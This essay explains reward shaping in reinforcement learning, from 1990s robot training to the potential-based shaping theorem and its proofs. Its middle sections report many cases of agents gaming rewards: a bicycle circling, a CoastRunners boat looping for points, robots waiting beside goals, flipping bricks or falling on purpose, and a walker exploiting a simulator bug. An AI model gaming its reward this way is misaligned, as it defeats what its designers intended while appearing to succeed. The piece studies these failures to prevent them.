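Robot builders in the 1990s had good reasons to add rewards anyway. A real robot can't make hundreds of thousands of attempts, its sensors are noisy, and things happen around it that it neither causes nor perceives. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) traces the use of shaping as reward design to Mataric's *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), which interpreted shaping as designing a more complex reward function.

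In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996), four robots had to collect pucks and bring them home. Each had wheels, a gripper, and sensors for collisions. They already had behaviours for avoiding obstacles, spreading out, searching, going home and resting, and they picked up and dropped pucks automatically. They had to learn which behaviour to use when. Each robot's choice depended on four yes-or-no facts: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was night. That makes 16 situations, with five behaviours to choose from in each. Mataric considered the task easy in theory because she had reduced it to these four facts. In practice, the robots kept getting in each other's way and couldn't try out all the situations equally often.

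Mataric rewarded a robot for reaching other goals besides dropping a puck at home, the only event a conventional scheme would have rewarded. She also used what she called progress estimators, which reward or punish a robot while it is still on its way to a goal. For example, a robot that has picked up a puck might keep losing reward for as long as it stays near the place where it found the puck. The estimators could also make a robot give up a behaviour that was making no progress.

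One of her arguments for progress estimators recalls Skinner's explanation of the pigeons' rituals. A robot with a puck may swerve to avoid another robot and happen to reach home. If it earns a reward only there, the reward strengthens swerving. With rewards for progress along the way, such an accident has less influence on what the robot learns.

Mataric measured how much of the correct policy the robots learned over 20 trials with three versions of the reward: a single reward for delivering a puck, rewards for several goals, and rewards for several goals plus progress estimators. In a second experiment, two six-legged robots learned to push a long box towards a light together. She concluded from the two experiments that intermediate rewards make learning possible in complicated surroundings and speed it up "in any domain", though the claim about any domain goes well beyond her two tasks.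 The designers of the foraging robots had already programmed a correct policy by hand for comparison, so they were in an unusually good position to choose helpful rewards.

Other groups wanted to get the reward more directly from a trainer's knowledge. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour that they had specified in advance. The robots learned through a classifier system, in which if-then rules compete for control of the robot, combined with a genetic algorithm that produces new rules from successful ones. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, Dorigo and Colombetti later translated an expert's instructions into rewards while a real robot carried out its task.

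*Incremental Robot Shaping*, which the two of them then wrote with Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, uses software called the reinforcement program as the trainer. The program rewards or punishes the robot for its latest action. A reward makes the robot more likely to take a similar action the next time it is in a similar situation, while a punishment makes it more likely to take the opposite action. This works well when there are only two actions to choose from, but a command made up of four on-off signals has 15 alternatives, and the exact opposite is only one of them.

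Urzelai and colleagues regard the reinforcement program as a specification of the behaviour the designer wants, which learning turns into a working controller. A robot may therefore behave wrongly because it has not learned what the program rewards, or because it has learned this but the program rewards the wrong thing. More training can help in the first case, but in the second it only makes the robot better at the wrong behaviour. So they recommend testing the finished behaviour separately from the learning, and add that teaching the right thing may be difficult.

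Colombetti and Dorigo also gave the robot a "reinforcement sensor" that indicated whether its last action had been rewarded or punished. A robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings can't carry out a sequence in which the right action depends on what happened earlier. With the reinforcement sensor, the robot could learn to respond to a punishment by correcting its mistake. In most reinforcement learning, the reward changes the policy, but the agent can't observe it when choosing its next action. An animal can hear a trainer's click, so it can use the click as information as well as be reinforced by it.

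The closest imitation of animal training came from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, Saksida and Touretzky (1997) worked with Amelia, a mobile robot with a gripper and a colour camera. Amelia had an innate behaviour of pursuing objects. The researchers trained it to do several different tasks by modifying this behaviour, for example by making a movement larger or changing its direction. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* describes each innate behaviour as a sequence of actions and the conditions under which each action becomes possible.

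This is much closer to how Skinner trained a dog than to a program that starts by pushing a cart at random. The trainer finds something the robot already does and changes it step by step towards the target. The trainer therefore depends on what the learner starts with, which is the limitation the Brelands had met. All of Amelia's tasks were variations on pursuing an object, so they can't show how well the method would work for a behaviour with no such starting point.

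### What the trainer did and the formula doesn't

The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* describes the technique as inspired by animal training. A reward function that rewards intermediate steps uses the trainer's idea of rewarding progress, but it usually leaves out the rest of what a trainer does.

A trainer stops rewarding an early step once the animal has mastered it. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a pole-balancing task to show what can happen if the reward continues. A sensible hint for a beginner is to move the cart in the direction the pole leans. If the program earns a small bonus each time it does this, the bonus helps at first. But a program that keeps the pole perfectly upright has no lean to correct, so it earns no bonus. The best policy for the original task then no longer earns the most reward. In their experiment, this did less damage than a similar bonus did in a maze-like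 task, because a program that keeps correcting a leaning pole is still balancing it.

The harm done by a permanent bonus can also depend on the discount factor, γ. In the earlier lever example, facing the lever forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − γ), while pressing it immediately has a return of 1. The two are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the program should never press, but at γ = 0.8 the endless bonus is worth only 0.5, so the program should press at once. Raising γ to make an agent more far-sighted may therefore turn a harmless bonus into one that keeps the agent from completing the task, even if the rewards stay the same.

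This is one reason why some early robots could get by with rather crude rewards. Urzelai and colleagues' reinforcement program judged each action immediately, and the learner made rewarded actions more likely without planning how to collect more rewards later. Their robot could also stop learning. A module controlling one part of its behaviour resumed learning only when its performance fell below a threshold, such as 90 per cent positive reinforcement. Both precautions limit how far a learner can go in pursuit of a reward for the wrong action, though neither corrects the reward itself.

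A trainer also watches the animal, and if a dog starts doing some useless trick for its food, she stops clicking. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 2002 paper on teaching a simulated robot to walk, points out that the shaping rewards designers had used until then were static, meaning they did not change with the learner's experience. A static reward for a transition is the same on the first day of training as on the last, whether the learner is a beginner who got there by luck or an expert who has found a way to exploit the reward.

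A formula can adapt, though. A percentile schedule, for example, adjusts its criterion to the animal's last few responses, so the same head lift may earn a click after some poor lifts and nothing after some good ones. This can't be written as a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. To fit it into the usual framework, the designer would have to include the record of recent lifts in the state. The agent might then learn that a few low-effort lifts now make it easier to earn rewards later. A dog could in principle learn this too, but its trainer would probably notice.

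The reward itself also differs. A click gradually loses its effect on a dog if the trainer stops following it with food. A bonus of 0.1 keeps its full value even if the agent never reaches the goal, because it is part of the sum that the agent maximises. Apart from discounting, ten such bonuses are worth as much as a goal reward of 1, and the agent does not become sated, as a rat does with food.

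Reinforcement learning has a closer counterpart to the click in the learner's own predictions. The pole-balancing program of 1985 learned to avoid regions that came before failures, although the designers had attached no penalty to those regions. In methods of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate V of the value of each state. After every step from a state s to a state s′, it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

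where r is the reward it has just received. If δ is positive, the step turned out better than the agent expected, so it raises its estimate for s and becomes more likely to take that step again.

In the earlier row of five cells, with a reward of 1 at one end and γ = 0.9, an agent might have learned that the cell next to the reward is worth 1 but still value the middle cell at 0. When it steps from the middle towards the reward, r is 0 and δ is 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9. Like a click, this marks a good move before the reward arrives. Once the agent has learned that the middle cell is worth 0.9, the same step gives a δ of 0. The signal fades as the agent masters the step, without a trainer having to withdraw it. If the designer removed the reward, the estimates would eventually fall to zero as the agent kept trying, much as a click loses its power without food.

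These predictions come entirely from the rewards in the task, so they can't conflict with them. But they form slowly when rewards are sparse, because the agent has to reach the goal at least once before it has anything to predict. Designers try to help the agent through this early period with a bonus, which remains after the predictions have formed. Harutyunyan and colleagues recall the best-known result, in which a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned rewards for making progress towards it and ended up riding in a loop.

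## Why can a reward for progress teach the wrong behaviour?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function had rewarded the circling.

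If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the goal, each lap brings it 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away again. The program is rewarded for the approach and not penalised for the retreat. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns the reward for 1,000 metres once. Seventeen laps earn slightly more, and the program can keep circling. But circling earns less per metre, since the bicycle covers about 188 metres for every 60 that count. With a low discount factor, the straight ride could therefore still be better.

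An added reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal in several ways. The agent may repeat a loop of actions that earns reward, wait beside the goal, end the episode early, or reach a rewarded milestone in a way that doesn't help with the task.

### Loops that pay

Klassen uses a small example to explain why the bicycle circles, and a version of it with discounting shows when circling is worthwhile. Four states, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and the agent starts in A. Every move round the ring gives a reward of −1. From D the agent can either move on to A or leave the ring, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. With these rewards alone, the agent should go straight to D and leave, since extra laps only reduce its total reward.

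To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. Each of them now earns 2. The move from D back to A earns no bonus and still costs 1, so the agent keeps most of what it earned for progress that it has just undone. Leaving at the first opportunity has a return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

and circling for ever has a return of

(2 + 2γ + 2γ² − γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

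because the agent earns the same four rewards again every four moves.

| Discount factor γ | Return from leaving at once | Return from circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 91 | 26 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 103 | 126 |

The agent's choice at D explains the switch. It can collect 100 now or do one more lap first. At γ = 0.99 the extra lap earns about 4.9, and the delay of four moves reduces the 100 to about 96.1. The total is about 101, so the agent does the lap. It faces the same choice when it returns to D, so it keeps doing laps and never collects the 100. At γ = 0.9 the lap earns about 3.9, but the delay reduces the 100 to less than 66, so the agent collects the 100 immediately. The two policies are equally good at a γ of about 0.988. Klassen's version has no discounting, so delay doesn't reduce the final reward and any lap with a net gain is worth doing.

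A slightly smaller bonus would have been harmless. With a bonus of 2.5 instead of 3, the extra lap at γ = 0.99 earns about 3.4, less than the 3.9 the agent loses through the delay. But to predict this, the designer has to know the discount factor, the length of the loop and the size of the final reward. In a realistic environment, she would have to check every loop the agent might find.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate the total bonus for such loops in general. Their bonus rewards every increase in closeness to the goal and does not penalise decreases. On a route that ends where it began, the increases and decreases are equal in total, so the bonus adds up to half of all the movement in closeness along the route. This is more than zero unless the closeness never changes.

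They apply this to an agent on a nine-by-nine grid that sees only the squares near it. Stepping to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, because the agent also has to turn round twice, at two actions each time. If closeness is measured along a straight line and scaled so that the distance from start to goal counts as 1, each trip earns about 0.118. Repeated for ever at γ = 0.99, the trips are worth about 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with a bonus of this kind in 20 runs, and none of them learned the task. This result fits the calculation well, but it doesn't show that every agent was stepping back and forth.

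In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards of the wrong form. One is the soccer robot that kept touching the ball. Its designers rewarded contact because a team needs the ball to score. Murphy describes the robot's behaviour as a loop between two states, touching the ball and not touching it. If the player can touch the ball on every other step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, touching it for ever is worth about 50 times as much as a single touch. If a goal ends the game, the player therefore maximises its total reward by touching the ball for ever and never scoring, even when a touch is worth only a fortieth of a goal.

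The most famous loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for getting further round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

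### Waiting beside the goal

In a proof about agents that work from images, *ViStep-RL* (2026) treats staying at the same level of progress as a loop of one step. A reward given at every step for the level already reached therefore rewards the agent for staying there.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends beside a goal and 50 for entering it, which ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, staying beside the goal forever gives a return of 100, so the agent should never enter, just as the program in the earlier example should never press its lever.

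A time limit changes the result but doesn't remove the incentive to wait. An agent that waits for n steps and then enters the goal gets a return of 100 − 50 × 0.99ⁿ, which keeps rising with n. If the episode stops after 101 steps and the agent can see the clock, it gets its highest return, about 82, by waiting for 100 steps and entering on the last one. A designer who only checked whether the agent had reached the goal would count this as a success.

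Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which a robot in a small grid world is meant to visit several tomato plants. The intended reward function counts only the first visit to each plant, so the robot gains nothing by going back. The faulty one also gives reward for being on the square with the sprinkler, so the optimal policy is to go there and stay. The world is small enough to establish with certainty that this policy is optimal. Seeing a robot stand still during training would not establish this, because the robot might not have learned anything better yet.

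In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another in episodes of 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Their rewards included 0.125 for having the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked. While they were designing these rewards, one agent held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

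With the values above, given at every step, an agent that holds the brick for the last 100 steps earns 25. Suppose that stacking it takes ten steps without reward and then earns 1 on each of the remaining 90. A skilled agent should stack. But if a failed attempt loses the brick for the rest of the episode, stacking earns more on average only for an agent that succeeds more than about 28 per cent of the time. A beginner earns more by holding the brick, and gets no practice at stacking while it does. So the unrewarded steps could have kept the agent from learning to stack, even if stacking was still the optimal policy.

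Subtracting reward when the agent loses progress stops it from gaining reward by going back and forth, but may leave it a reason to wait. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robot arms, considers a reward equal to the progress after each step minus the progress before it. It warns that a robot with this reward will prefer a safe, unfinished state to a risky attempt at finishing.

Suppose a robot has completed 0.8 of a job, finishing earns a task reward of 1, and the next movement will either finish the job or ruin it for good. With the task reward alone, the robot should try however small its chance of success, because standing still earns nothing. With the progress reward added, success earns 1 + 0.2 and failure loses 0.8, so the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. The progress reward changes the best choice without creating a loop, because it makes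 failure worse than standing still.

In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot had to find a good position for viewing its target. At every step it earned a reward that depended on its direction relative to the target and its distance from the best viewing position. During training it often rotated back and forth on the spot until time ran out, even though it was penalised for running out of time. It may have been rotating to collect the reward for direction, or it may not yet have learned to travel. Either way, turning towards the target counted as progress under this reward, even if the robot got no closer. The researchers added a reward for moving forward.

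### Ending the episode early

A designer who wants an agent to hurry may penalise it for every step. Suppose a walking robot receives −1 per step and a reward of 20 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and falling over ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted step penalties total about 39.5 and the goal reward is worth about 12.2 from the start, so walking to the goal has a return of about −27. Falling over on the first step has a return of −1, so that is the optimal policy.

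The designer can raise the prize above 63, add a penalty of more than about 26 for falling, or reduce the penalty for each step. The values that work depend on the length of the walk, so a reward that works for a robot 50 steps from its goal may teach it to fall over if the goal is moved further away.

A constant penalty per step does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because a penalty of 1 lowers the return of every policy by 1/(1 − γ). But if the agent can end the episode, it can avoid further penalties by doing so. A constant reward per step instead gives the agent a reason to keep the episode going, even if the only way to do so is to avoid the goal.

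Penalties can also make an agent do nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on combining penalties for mistakes along the way with a reward for the outcome, calls this the inaction trap. When the agents trained on penalties alone, their success at the task fell to zero in every run. This case is more extreme than the walking robot's because there was no reward at all, but in both cases the agent is penalised least when it avoids the work.

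Some designers end episodes early to prevent unwanted behaviour. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid robot learns to keep one foot on a skateboard and push with the other, and it earns rewards as the board moves. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds but stops early if the foot on the board shifts by more than 5 centimetres, so the robot has to learn a steady stance before it can collect much reward for moving. Other rules stop the episode if both feet are on the board or the trunk gets too low, to rule out solutions such as standing on the deck or crawling along in a split.

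Ending the episode punishes the robot here because it loses the rewards it could have earned in the remaining time. If the robot were penalised at every step instead, the same rules would reward it for putting both feet on the board, because the penalties would stop. So a designer can't judge a rule for ending episodes without knowing whether the agent can expect to gain or lose reward by continuing.

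Even when ending the episode is a punishment, the agent may avoid it in the wrong way. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a legged robot to follow a commanded speed without falling. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle, which prevented a fall but failed to follow the commanded speed. The researchers added a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the command. This gives the robot another incentive to cross, but the researchers also have to balance the bonus against the other rewards.

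### Milestones reached in the wrong way

Rewards for progress depend on something the designer can measure, such as a distance, a contact or a height. This measure is a proxy for the progress she cares about, and it may be accurate for every behaviour she has thought of but wrong for one she hasn't.

Popov and colleagues found another fault while designing rewards for the robot arm. The arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which turns upwards when the brick is flipped.

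Suppose that both bricks are 2 centimetres tall. The bottom face of the first brick is at a height of 0 when the brick stands upright on the table, 2 centimetres when the arm stacks it on the other brick, and about 2 centimetres when the arm flips it over on the table. A reward based on this height alone is therefore about the same for a stacked brick and a flipped one. Flipping is easier and quicker, so an agent that discounts later rewards should flip the brick.

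The designer could also require the top face to be above the bottom face, which would rule out the flip. Krakovna and colleagues add that the bottom of the first brick has to line up with the top of the other. But each of these conditions only prevents a mistake that somebody has already thought of.

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when it is rewarded for a milestone it has actually reached. Popov and colleagues mention that the rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes produced a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The arm was holding the brick, so the measurement was correct, but the reward for grasping didn't depend on whether the arm could then stack the brick.

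*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to fall with as little damage as possible, especially to its head and torso. In preliminary experiments, the researchers rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms, as a person might. It pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints. The reward was meant to reduce damage, but the robot could earn it by bracing in a way that caused damage. The researchers then switched to rewards based more directly on damage to the body, joints and motors, and kept human assumptions about how to fall to a minimum.

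A fault in the reward may show up only when the learner is good enough to exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that even if the reward is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses. A weak learner in the four-state ring might leave at D and never discover that another lap is worth more. A designer could then replace it with a better learner, change nothing else, and get worse behaviour.

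### Is the shaping reward or the task reward at fault?

To find out which reward is at fault, a designer can remove the shaping reward and work out which policy is optimal under the task reward alone. If that policy produces the behaviour she wants, the shaping reward caused the problem. In the four-state ring, for example, an agent without the bonuses should leave as soon as it reaches D. But if the unwanted behaviour is still optimal, the task reward is at fault.

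For CoastRunners, this test points to the task reward. OpenAI's agent trained on the game's own score, and without the points for targets it would have earned little reward for racing. OpenAI therefore presents the case as a misspecified reward function, while Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward. OpenAI's description fits better, because the agent had no separate reward for finishing that the points could have distorted. The other reading makes sense from the point of view of a game designer, who places targets along a course to draw players round it.

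The disagreement about the flipped brick is the reverse. Krakovna and colleagues use it to show how hard it is to specify the final outcome of a task, which would make it a fault in the task reward. Popov and colleagues say they already had a correct reward for the finished stack, and the mistake was in the grasping reward, one of the shaping rewards they had added for intermediate steps.

Faulty shaping rewards and faulty task rewards need different repairs. A designer can shrink or remove a faulty shaping reward, or replace it with a potential-based one, which can't change the optimal policy. These changes don't fix a faulty task reward. In CoastRunners, a harmless shaping reward might have helped the agent sooner find the lagoon where it could keep scoring without finishing the race. OpenAI suggests that the agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to finish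 the race, or from people's judgements of how it plays.

The test doesn't always give a clear answer, because many robots learn from a weighted sum of rewards and penalties. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, for instance, has two main objectives, following the commanded speed and staying up, but it also has penalties for jerky movements, joints near their limits and unwanted contact. The joint-limit penalty can help the robot learn, but it can also be part of what the designer wants from the finished robot. She has to decide which of these rewards and penalties she would still care about after training before she can say which one is at fault.

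Sometimes neither reward is the main problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. It separates cases in which a system exploits the training signal from cases in which it breaks a constraint that the developers thought the environment imposed. An example from Krakovna and colleagues fits the second category. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A reward for moving forward might have worked well with more accurate physics. Collections like these show how varied the failures are, but not how common, because researchers are more likely to remember and submit the surprising ones.

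An experimenter can also design a study to keep the possible causes of wrong behaviour separate. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies an agent whose task reward differs from what its designers want. To learn within a practical amount of training, the agent also needs extra rewards based on its position, which could have become a second source of error. The researchers therefore used potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy, so if that policy is still wrong, the shaping can't be the reason.

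## Which intermediate rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The bicycle agent gained reward by circling because it earned reward for moving toward the goal and lost none for moving away from it. Circling would have gained it nothing if it had lost exactly as much moving away as it earned moving closer. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out what form a shaping reward must take so that it never changes which policies are optimal.

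The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising she thinks the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with this shaping reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. It holds for any choice of potentials, sensible or not. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potentials to a landscape. The agent earns by climbing and pays for descending, and a walk that ends where it began makes no profit.

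The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the guarantee to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues proved it again and added a partial converse about shaping rewards of any other form.

### The ring with potentials

In the earlier ring of four states, a bonus of 3 for each of three forward moves made it optimal to circle for ever. Suppose the designer instead gives A, B, C and D the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, as Klassen does, and sets the potential to 0 once the agent has left the ring. At γ = 0.99, moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 0, or 2.97. The next two moves earn 2.94 and 2.91, so the agent still gets nearly 3 for each. But moving from D back to A earns 0.99 × 0 − 9, or −9. Over a whole lap, the discounted sum is

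2.97 + 0.99 × 2.94 + 0.99² × 2.91 − 0.99³ × 9 = 0

The designer pays for progress and charges for losing it.

She also subtracts 9 from the agent's reward when it leaves the ring, because the potential drops to 0 there too. This can't affect the agent's choice at D, even though it looks like a penalty for success, because the agent loses the same 9 whichever way it goes.

| State | Potential | Optimal value without shaping | Optimal value with shaping |
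|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 94.06 | 94.06 |
| B | 3 | 96.02 | 93.02 |
| C | 6 | 98 | 92 |
| D | 9 | 100 | 91 |

Shaping lowers each value by exactly the potential of the state. At D, doing another lap before leaving is worth 92.1 without shaping and 83.1 with it. In both cases, this is 7.9 less than leaving at once.

The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but it must be the same discount factor the agent uses, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If the designer of the ring leaves it out, the shaping rewards are 3, 3, 3 and −9. These add up to zero without discounting, but an agent with γ = 0.99 receives the positive rewards before the negative one and gains about 0.18 on each lap. In the ring, the penalty of 1 per move outweighs this gain. In a task without such a penalty, the gain could be enough to keep the agent circling.

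The formula also removes the incentive to wait. An agent that stays in a state with potential Φ receives γΦ − Φ at each step, a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ, and over an endless wait the discounted penalties add up to Φ. The earlier robot has done 0.8 of a job, and its next movement will either finish the job, for a task reward of 1, or ruin it. With a plain progress reward, trying was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 40 per cent.

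Now let the potential be the share of the job done, but 0 once the job is finished or ruined. Waiting for ever gives a total reward of −0.8, ruining the job gives −0.8 at once, and finishing it gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Trying therefore has an expected reward of 0.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = p − 0.8, where p is the chance of success. This is better than waiting however small p is, as it was with the task reward alone.

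### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The simplest proof follows the agent along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards contribute

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

to the return. The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses to its two ends. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a path of finite length, what remains after n steps is

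γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Because the result holds for every path, it also holds for the average over paths when actions have random outcomes.

A second proof, which Klassen's slides set out, works with values instead of paths. Let Q(s, a) be the optimal value of taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

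Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over the states s′ that may come next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

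The middle terms on the right are the shaping reward. If Q′(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward F added. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal value of action a in state s for that task.

Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. It can change how states compare with each other. In the ring, D has the highest value of the four states without shaping and the lowest with it. But an agent in D chooses among the actions available in D, and shaping doesn't change their order.

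The argument also holds for policies that aren't optimal. The action the policy picks replaces the maximum in the equation, and the policy's value again falls by Φ(s). A policy whose return from some state is 5 below the best possible is therefore still 5 below it with shaping. This matters because training usually stops before the agent has found an optimal policy, and a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is just as close to optimal in the original one.

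Without discounting (γ = 1), the leftover term Φ(sₙ) doesn't fade, however long the path, so the proof needs the extra conditions that Klassen lists. The task must have a final state that the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing more, every policy must reach this state with probability 1, and the state's potential must be 0. The leftover is then zero for every path. The ring breaks the second condition, since a policy can circle for ever, but this does no harm because each lap lowers the total reward by 4 with or without the potentials. The potential at the end of an episode also matters with discounting, because γⁿ is still well above zero after a short path.

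### Shaping rewards of any other form

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, gives the full statement of the converse from Ng and colleagues. If no potential function Φ produces the shaping reward F, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. F may still be harmless in the designer's own task.

The bad task arises because, unless F is potential-based, two routes to the same state can give different returns from the shaping rewards. Let z be a state where the agent can stay for ever, and let γ be below 1. From any state s, the agent can go straight to z and stay there, for a return of G(s) from the shaping rewards alone. If it instead passes through another state u on the way, the shaping rewards return F(s, u) + γG(u). If the two routes always gave the same return, F(s, u) would equal G(s) − γG(u) for every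 pair of states, so F would be potential-based, with Φ = −G.

So if F is not potential-based, it rewards the two routes differently for at least one pair of states. If the detour through u earns 1 more from F, we can build a task in which these two routes are the only options and the task reward makes the direct one better by 0.5. Adding F then changes the optimal route from the direct one to the detour.

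This construction relies on being free to choose how actions lead from state to state, so Harutyunyan and colleagues limit the converse to a designer who knows nothing about these transitions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) covers the case where the transitions are already fixed and only the task reward can vary. It proves that F is then safe for every task reward exactly when all policies are equally good under F alone.

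For one direction of the proof, if the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal without F, so every policy must also be optimal with it. For the other, if every policy has the same return under F, adding F changes all returns by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The designer can therefore test F by setting the task reward to zero and checking whether the agent still has a reason to prefer one policy to another. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move in the ring, it does, because it earns more by going round than by leaving. With the potentials, every policy that starts from A has a total shaping return of 0.

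A shaping reward can fail this test and still do no harm. A reward for each correct choice in the 20-choice task isn't potential-based if the potential is 0 after a mistake, but the correct choices are best with or without it. In the ring, a bonus of 2.5 was harmless at γ = 0.99 only because leaving earned 100. If leaving earned 80, the delay from an extra lap would reduce the discounted value of that reward by about 3.2, but the lap would earn 3.4, so the agent would circle forever.

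For a single known task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies, which include more than potential-based shaping. To use the other changes, a designer has to know which policies are optimal, or at least enough about them to be sure that her bonus won't change which ones are. A designer who adds shaping because she can't solve the task rarely knows this.

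Two familiar changes to a reward are safe without any such knowledge. One is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, and Ng and colleagues mention that this preserves the optimal policies. The other is adding a constant penalty per step in a task that never ends. The theorem covers this case because, at γ = 0.99, giving every state a potential of 100 produces a shaping reward of −1 at each step.

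### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any potentials, but some help the agent much more than others. The ideal potential of a state is its optimal value. In the ring, these values are the 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100 from the table. Moving from A to B then earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 96.02 − 94.06, or about 1, which cancels the penalty for the move. The other two forward moves also come to zero, and so does leaving, since 100 − 100 is 0. Going from D back to A comes to −7.9. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because every right move earns 0 and the only wrong one loses 7.9 at once.

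When the potential is the optimal value V, the agent receives r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each step. This is the same expression as δ, the signal a learner uses to compare a step with its own predictions. Because V is already optimal, the signal is correct from the start of training, before the learner has made any predictions. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's current estimate of the values as the potential, so nobody has to supply one.

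A designer who knew the optimal values would have no need for training, so in practice she looks for a rough estimate. The distance to the goal is one source. Ng and colleagues tried it on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where every step costs 1 and nothing is discounted. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. By always heading for the goal, it gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so from d squares away, counted along rows and columns, it needs roughly d/0.8 steps. This gives the potential

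Φ(s) = −d/0.8

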